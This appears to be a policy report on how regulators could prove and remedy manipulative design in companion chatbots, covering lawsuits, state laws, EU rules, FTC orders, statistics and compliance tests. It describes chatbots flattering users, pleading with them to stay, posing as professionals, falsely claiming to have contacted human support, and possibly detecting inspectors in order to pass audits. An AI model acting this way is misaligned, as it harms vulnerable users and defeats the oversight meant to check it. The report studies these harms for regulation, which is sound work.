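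Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children through its companion chatbots. The company has since entered bankruptcy. In October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case asking for protections in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). The attorneys general say Character.AI's chatbots posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualized and violent conduct, and encouraged children to hide content from their parents.

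The notice is a request to the bankruptcy court, but not for a ruling on whether the chatbots were unfair. Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer law, but it limits the state's ability to collect money because other creditors also have claims. What happens to the assets may therefore matter more than a penalty. Character.AI's users told its characters sensitive things about themselves, and a buyer could use those conversations to build a more persuasive companion.

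### The Meta verdicts and settlement

The nearest precedents come from social media. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and set penalties of $375 million. The jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and had engaged in unconscionable practices, which in New Mexico include taking advantage of a person's lack of knowledge or experience to a grossly unfair degree. The second finding is useful to a state with a similar law, especially in a case about a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers. But the jury did not have to weigh Instagram's benefits, which the federal test would have required.

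The Los Angeles verdict against Meta the same month is less directly relevant. It came in a young woman's private negligence lawsuit, so the jury decided whether Meta had taken reasonable care, not whether the design was an unfair practice. The jury did accept that the design contributed to an injury, which is encouraging for a state that has trouble proving causation.

In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' use of social media. The Associated Press puts the value at $18 billion and says that Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Chatbot companies' lawyers will notice a sum that large, but the settlement is a poor guide to the law because the trial ended without a judgment on whether features that encourage long use are unfair. A company may settle because it expects to lose, fears what its documents will show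 in public, or has investors who dislike uncertainty.

These cases also relied heavily on claims of deception. New Mexico won partly on claims that Meta had made false statements, and the settled litigation also included claims that Meta had lied, so it is impossible to know what the unfairness claims would have achieved alone. A chatbot company that has made few promises about safety would face less legal risk than Meta did.

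Still, the settlement could be useful evidence, because Meta's new measures may show that companies can afford to protect minors at a very large scale, which is relevant to the benefits side of the test. Meta also urged its competitors to adopt similar measures because the settlement did not bind them, and OpenAI now makes the same appeal for rules that cover everyone.

### Companion-chatbot laws

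A legislature can avoid the argument over injury by requiring or forbidding particular conduct. Early examples include New York's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243, which followed in January 2026. Mills also lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among the laws that now restrict these products. Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, comes closest to addressing sycophantic or emotionally manipulative design.

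| Law | Main duties | Does it address flattery or farewell tactics? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | No | The attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; have a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | No | People injured by a violation |
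| Washington, HB 2225 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; have a suicide protocol; avoid manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Yes, for minors | The attorney general and consumers |

Compliance with the disclosure rules is easy to check, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest the rules will do little about flattery. Suicide protocols directly address the most serious injury, and a state can enforce them without proving that the chatbot made a particular user suicidal.

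An early version of California's SB 243 would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed those provisions before the bill passed. The governor vetoed a separate bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on the attorney general's priorities. However, users cannot sue under the law merely because a chatbot was too agreeable.

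Washington's law covers conduct that California's leaves out. Its list of manipulative techniques, which applies to minors, includes excessive praise meant to create attachment and displays of loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. A violation counts as unfair or deceptive under the state's consumer law, so an enforcer does not have to analyze injury, avoidability and benefits in each case. Companies can still raise First Amendment objections, and "excessive" praise will be harder to define than a plea to stay after the user says goodbye.

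### The European rules

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, sets a different test from the American one. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behavior of an average consumer. If the trader could foresee that a practice was likely to affect mainly a group that is vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. They do not have to show that anyone suffered a substantial injury, or that the harm exceeds the benefits.

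The directive also forbids aggressive practices, in which harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. In guidance published in 2021, the European Commission said that continuing to use a service counts as a decision. A farewell tactic that keeps someone chatting could therefore be an aggressive practice even without proof of lost sleep or money, which would avoid the difficulty that lost time creates in the United States. An authority would still have to show that the pressure significantly impaired the user's freedom of choice, and a mild "before you go" might not.

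The directive gives children more specific protection by banning advertisements that directly urge them to buy a product or to persuade adults to buy it for them. A companion chatbot that tells a 12-year-old to buy more messages to keep talking would come close to breaking that rule if a court treated the chatbot's words as advertising.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if this materially distorts people's behavior, whether or not that is the system's objective, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

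That ban requires significant harm, so it is closer to the American test than the 2005 directive is. A European regulator would face the same gap in the evidence about flattery, and would also have to argue that a model that learned to flatter from user ratings was using a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities omits that word, so it may be a better basis for a case about children.

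Data-protection law has so far been a more practical tool against the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. Italy fined the company €5 million under the EU's privacy regulation without needing to decide whether Replika's displays of affection manipulated anyone. Mills reports that inadequate age verification was among the grounds for the fine.

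## The evidence a regulator would need, and the remedies it could support

Most of the evidence that could decide an unfairness case against a chatbot company is in the company's own files. In September 2025 the FTC sought some of it by sending 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These orders require a company to answer questions for a study without accusing it of a violation. The FTC says its commissioners approved the orders 3-0.

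### What the 6(b) orders demand

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered demands, and a company official must swear to the answers. The order covers any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment, so it includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

| Subject | What each company must supply | What it could help to prove |
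|---|---|---|
| Monetization | Monthly revenue by source and age group, and any link the company has found between revenue and engagement | The company profits from the design |
| Engagement | Plans and features that make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including features that did so unintentionally | The company chose the practice or kept it |
| Testing | The harms it looked for, the safeguards it rejected and why, and the job title of whoever approved each release | The company knew of a risk and could have reduced it |
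| Characters | The 100 most popular characters each year, and the instructions behind the 25 most popular in each age group | Pleas to stay come from the company, or from users who write characters |
| Complaints | Monthly counts by topic and age group, the complaints themselves without names, and documents about employees' concerns | Users or staff had told the company about the harm |

The FTC wants many of the figures reported separately for children under 13, teenagers, adults aged 18 to 24 and older adults. For time spent, it asks for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. These figures are more useful than an average, which can look harmless even if one user in twenty chats through the night.

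None of the order's 23 demands mentions sycophancy or the reward signals that can produce it. A general question about how the company trained its models should cover both, but a company could answer it vaguely. Under the order, companies must also withhold the contents of users' conversations where federal privacy law forbids disclosure, so the FTC may receive counts and summaries but few transcripts. It could learn more by asking users for their consent or by having the company run an agreed test on its own logs.

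The FTC has not published any findings. Its chairman, Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that data was arriving and that the report should appear "sometime next year". Studies of this kind usually take about five years. He wants to understand the market before suing anyone, and said the answers would help the agency judge whether companies' claims about their products are false. Such evidence would be more useful for a deception case than for an unfairness case.

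State investigators are asking for similar records. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) describes scrutiny of ChatGPT's engagement hooks, memory and agreeable tone. New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention, minors, older people and OpenAI's internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

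### Proof for each part of the test

A regulator has to show that the company engaged in the practice and then prove every part of the three-part test. The table separates causation from the size of the injury because proving each takes different evidence.

| What the regulator must prove | Best proof | Weaker substitute | How the company would attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company engages in the practice | Training records, and a random sample of real conversations | An outside audit of the app | The auditors used artificial prompts or an old version |
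| The practice causes injury or is likely to | A randomized comparison of the product with and without the design | A change in harm after a model update, or medical testimony about one user | Something else changed, or the user was already ill |
| The injury is substantial | Purchase, medical and employment records from a random sample of users | Surveys and complaints | People misremember, and distress is not ordinarily an injury |
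| Users could not reasonably avoid it | Records of users who repeatedly tried to quit and were drawn back | Experiments on whether people notice the design or heed warnings | Most users leave without difficulty |
| Benefits do not outweigh it | A company test in which users lost little when the design was removed | A rival product without the design | Users preferred the original, and the rival differs in other ways |

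Causation will usually be the hardest part to prove from outside the company. Published trials show that some designs change opinions, attachment or time spent, but they have not connected those changes to illness or lost income. A company with millions of users can look for that connection directly.

### Training records, product tests and launch decisions

A regulator would first need the reward signals for each released version, the weight the developer gave each one, the dates of those weights, and any tests the company ran with a signal removed. A list of signals alone would not be enough, because several can act together. OpenAI uses many at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. In the GPT-4o update, the user ratings became a problem in combination with other changes.

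The most damaging product-test evidence would be a record that a company released a chatbot version after an A/B test found that it increased messages and worsened users' wellbeing. Such a record may not exist, because the company would have had to measure wellbeing. OpenAI's account of its A/B tests does not mention doing so. A regulator can fairly criticize a company for not measuring harm, but the missing measurement does not prove that harm occurred.

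Records of launch decisions show what managers knew and when. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) reports that OpenAI's executives began receiving puzzling emails in March 2025, a month before the flattering update, from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Also that March, the company's study with MIT reported that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but the idea went unused for months.

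A regulator could argue that OpenAI ignored an easy safeguard. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the study was weak. Three employees told the reporters that some colleagues thought it too small and not rigorously designed, and its findings about heavy use were only correlations. The episode is good evidence that the company knew of a possible risk, but much weaker evidence that it knew its product was hurting people.

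Witnesses can establish what such documents mean. *Meta struggled to overcome damning testimony before record US settlement* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta may have had its worst day in court just before its settlement with the states.

Conversation logs show what users received. Investigators should draw a random sample within each age group, add extra conversations from the heaviest users, and weight the results so that those users do not distort the total. The people who judge the replies should not know which version of the chatbot produced them. With 1,000 farewells from an age group, investigators could estimate a rate near 37 percent to within about 3 percentage points. The company would point out that it has guessed many users' ages, so the regulator should repeat the calculation for users whose ages are more certain.

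Logs can also disappear or change hands. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, someone has bid $10 million in Character.AI's bankruptcy for assets including the app and the records of users' conversations. A regulator should demand early that a company preserve its records, and should limit what anyone may do with them because they are sensitive.

### A worked example of a randomized holdout

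A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who do not get a feature that everyone else gets. It lets a company run a randomized trial on its own product.

Take again the invented companion app with 2 million users, which pleads with everyone who says goodbye. The company randomly picks 500,000 users to receive a polite farewell for a year and another 500,000 to keep receiving the plea. It then asks both groups whether staying up with the app made them miss work or school or see a doctor. One in five people answer, or 100,000 in each group. Of these, 600 in the plea group and 500 in the polite group say yes.

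- difference = 0.60% − 0.50% = 0.10 percentage points
- standard error = √[(0.006 × 0.994 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 100,000] ≈ 0.033 points
- 95 percent confidence interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.033, or about 0.035 to 0.165 points

If the plea has the same effect on all 2 million users, it harms about 2,000 extra people a year, with an interval of about 700 to 3,300. Since the interval excludes zero, chance is unlikely to explain the effect. But the regulator should give the court the whole range, because the highest figure is nearly five times the lowest.

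The sample has to be this large because the harm is rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 points, the company needs about 86,000 replies from each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.006 × 0.994 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.001² ≈ 86,000

With only 1,000 replies from each group, the interval would run from about −0.55 to 0.75 points. The company could then say that its study had found no significant harm, even though the study was too small to have much chance of finding any.

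The company's strongest objection would be that 80 percent of users did not answer the survey. If users harmed by the app were more likely to reply, and they recognized the plea as the cause, the survey would exaggerate the plea's effect. If the plea drove harmed users away and they ignored the survey, the survey would understate the effect. The regulator should compare response rates between the groups and check the answers against records that don't depend on users replying, such as use after midnight and refund requests.

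The analysis also has to count everyone in the group they started in, including those who quit, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable. The company should name its main outcome before it looks at the data. If it tests twenty unrelated outcomes that the plea does not affect, on average one will look significant by chance.

This design puts nobody at new risk, since all users were already receiving the plea. But if early results point to serious harm, the company should stop the plea for everyone without waiting for the year to end.

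The 6(b) orders cover only information that a company already has, so they cannot require a company to run such a trial. But they do cover past A/B tests, in which the company assigned users at random. Analysts could return to those groups and count cancellations, late-night use or signs of distress that nobody examined at the time. The comparison is good only while the groups remain on different versions, because differences that appear after everyone gets the winning version are hard to interpret.

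### What a sudden model change can show

Without random assignment, a regulator can look for a sharp change in harm when the model changed. The GPT-4o update is a good candidate because OpenAI has given exact dates for its release and reversal. If some harm rose with the update and fell after the reversal, coincidence would be a less convincing explanation than if the harm had only risen.

A comparison group helps to remove changes that affected everyone. Suppose that signs of delusion rose from 0.070 to 0.080 percent among people using GPT-4o that week, and from 0.070 to 0.074 percent among people using OpenAI's other models. These figures are invented. The estimated effect is the first rise minus the second:

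(0.080 − 0.070) − (0.074 − 0.070) = 0.006 percentage points

Among 500 million users, that would be 30,000 people. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 50,000. The smaller estimate is sound only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. The regulator can check whether they did so in the weeks before it.

OpenAI would have several good objections. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, so flattery may not explain the whole effect. The flattering version was fully in place only over a weekend, when people may use a chatbot differently. Publicity may have led some users to provoke flattery on purpose. The episode was too short to reveal dependence or any illness that takes weeks to develop.

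Other changes could help answer different questions. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o daily when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. Comparing their health before and after the retirement could show how losing a model affects attached users, but not how the model affects new ones. Another change is more useful for studying pressure to stay. TechRadar reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which is similar to the "one more thing" farewell. If conversations became shorter after the update and users were equally satisfied, the teasers had probably been prolonging conversations without giving users much.

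### What consumer complaints can and cannot prove

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year. Gizmodo obtained them through a public records request in 2025 for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Some concerned fake ChatGPT sites or subscriptions that were hard to cancel, but others were much more serious. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia reported going more than 24 hours without sleep after the chatbot described assassination threats and, when asked, said they were real.

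These accounts are useful leads because they give dates and symptoms, and an investigator could ask the writers for transcripts and medical records. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes an FTC spokesperson saying that the agency uses complaints to help target its investigations. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about AI companies and, like Gizmodo, could not verify them.

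Complaints are almost useless for estimating how common a harm is. Ninety-three complaints about a service with 700 million weekly users is about one for every 7.5 million users, and many had nothing to do with mental health. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, though the Pulitzer Center reports that the company has since said its estimates may change significantly. Even so, the gap is far too large for complaints to serve as a count. Most people who are harmed never write to the FTC, and someone who is delusional may not recognize the harm.

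A regulator could also use dates to rule out the flattering update as the cause of some reported harms. Before that update, a Utah complaint was made in March 2025, and a user in Washington described a destabilizing conversation on April 11.

Several people quote ChatGPT's statements about its own design as evidence. According to one complaint, the chatbot said it was programmed to deceive users. Such statements are worthless as proof of design, because a sycophantic chatbot may agree with an accusation as readily as with anything else. A regulator would need the company's training records to show intent.

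Some complaints would help the defence. In the file FedScoop published, one user abroad describes uncontrollable shaking after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and says a psychiatrist had seen improvement while the model was available. A regulator that relies on the Utah complaint has to take this one seriously too, as evidence that removing a product can hurt people.

Complaints sent to the company are more valuable than those sent to the FTC because they show what the company had been told, and the company can match each one to an account. A hundred similar complaints followed by no investigation would be strong evidence that the company knew about the problem, even if some later proved mistaken.

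### How much proof each step requires

An agency needs very little evidence to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. A 6(b) study doesn't even require suspicion. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which the commissioners approved for this study, cited media reports that some companies had not adequately evaluated the risks to children.

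Before the FTC issues a complaint, its commissioners must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and must think a case would serve the public interest. Internal documents and a credible audit could be enough for that. To win, the FTC must prove each part of its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each part is more likely true than not.

The legal standard of proof differs from the scientific convention of 95 percent confidence. A judge may find causation even when a study falls short of statistical significance, if documents and medical testimony also support that finding. A statistically significant result can still be insufficient if the study was biased or measured something that is not an injury.

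The FTC can also ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which stops a practice while the case continues. The court weighs the agency's likelihood of success against the harm an injunction would do. The FTC has to prove its case to get a permanent injunction.

The federal statute allows these court cases when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court held that conduct which ended long ago does not qualify unless the company is about to repeat it. OpenAI's reversed update would therefore be a poor basis for an injunction, while a companion app that still sends teenagers pleading messages every night would be a much better one. The FTC's internal procedure can address past conduct but is slower.

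### Matching remedies to the proof

A ban on manipulative messages when users say goodbye needs the narrowest proof, because it changes only one kind of message. The regulator would still have to show a substantial injury, and its case would fail for most adults because they could reasonably avoid that injury. The ban therefore fits best where the users are minors or the company obstructs people who try to leave. It should specify which messages it forbids, since the Eleventh Circuit struck down the LabMD order for failing to identify a specific practice.

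A limit on using engagement as a training target affects the whole product, so it should require more evidence than a narrower remedy. The regulator would need evidence that the target produced the harmful behavior, ideally from comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the target and one without it. The order should still let the company measure how long people chat, because it needs that information to find users who are chatting at four in the morning.

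Audits are easier to justify once the regulator has proved a violation. Courts allow FTC orders to go beyond the exact conduct in the case if the extra terms are reasonably related to it. If a company released models without testing for a known risk, a requirement for regular outside testing is closely related to what it did wrong.

Warnings suit dangers that users can avoid once they know about them. One paying user told the FTC that ChatGPT had said several times that it had contacted human support, and later said this was false. If the chatbot cannot contact staff, a notice saying so would let users know not to wait for a reply. Warnings are less suited to flattery, because people in the warning experiments mostly continued to accept it.

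To justify an age limit, a regulator would need evidence about minors and evidence that a milder remedy would fail. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Trying these milder measures first is the better approach at present, because no randomized trial has shown what companion chatbots do to minors. The case for an age limit would be stronger if a company had tried safer defaults and continued to injure children.

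A regulator seeking refunds must prove that consumers lost money, and federal law makes refunds hard to get. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot obtain them through its ordinary power to seek injunctions. For a practice that no FTC rule covers, the agency must first win a final order and then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". States often have broader powers. Florida is asking for damages, penalties and disgorgement of the money OpenAI gained from the conduct, according to PPC Land (2026).

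A regulator also has to decide whom to repay. In the earlier example of purchases made under pressure, a third of the app's 300,000 buyers bought messages because of the plea. The company's test shows that they lost $1.2 million in total but doesn't identify them. The company could pay $4 to every buyer, but most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. It could instead offer full refunds for purchases made within a few minutes of a goodbye, which would be more accurate but miss some of the people who lost money.

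### Measuring compliance

Each remedy needs a test that the company cannot easily pass while continuing as before.

| Remedy | How an inspector would check | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on farewell tactics | Say goodbye from many ordinary-looking accounts and sample real farewells | Plead just before the goodbye, or in a notification an hour later |
| Limit on engagement as a training target | Examine reward signals, weights and release decisions | Train on a substitute that rises with engagement, such as predicted return visits |
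| Audits | Let the regulator approve the auditor and keep some test questions secret | Tune the model to the published questions |
| Warnings | Test whether users understand the risk and act differently | Display the warning where people soon stop noticing it |
| Age limits | Measure errors separately for minors and adults | Avoid collecting signs that a user is young |
| Refunds | Compare payments with purchase records | Make claims so tedious that few people file them |

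The order should set the limit in advance. Suppose it allows pleas after no more than 1 percent of farewells, and inspectors send 1,000 farewells. If 25 receive a plea, the estimated rate is 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.5 percent. The whole interval is above the limit, so the company fails. If only 12 receive one, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.9 percent, which includes the limit, so the inspectors need a larger sample. These intervals assume that the farewells are independent. If all 1,000 went to the same three characters, they would reveal much less about the app than 1,000 independent ones.

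Inspectors should test accounts with long histories as well as new ones, because a companion chatbot with a record of two years of personal conversations may behave differently than it does with a new user. They should then compare the results with a sample of real conversations. If the chatbot answers 0.5 percent of inspectors' farewells with pleas to stay, but 5 percent of similar farewells from real users, the company may have learned to recognize the inspectors.
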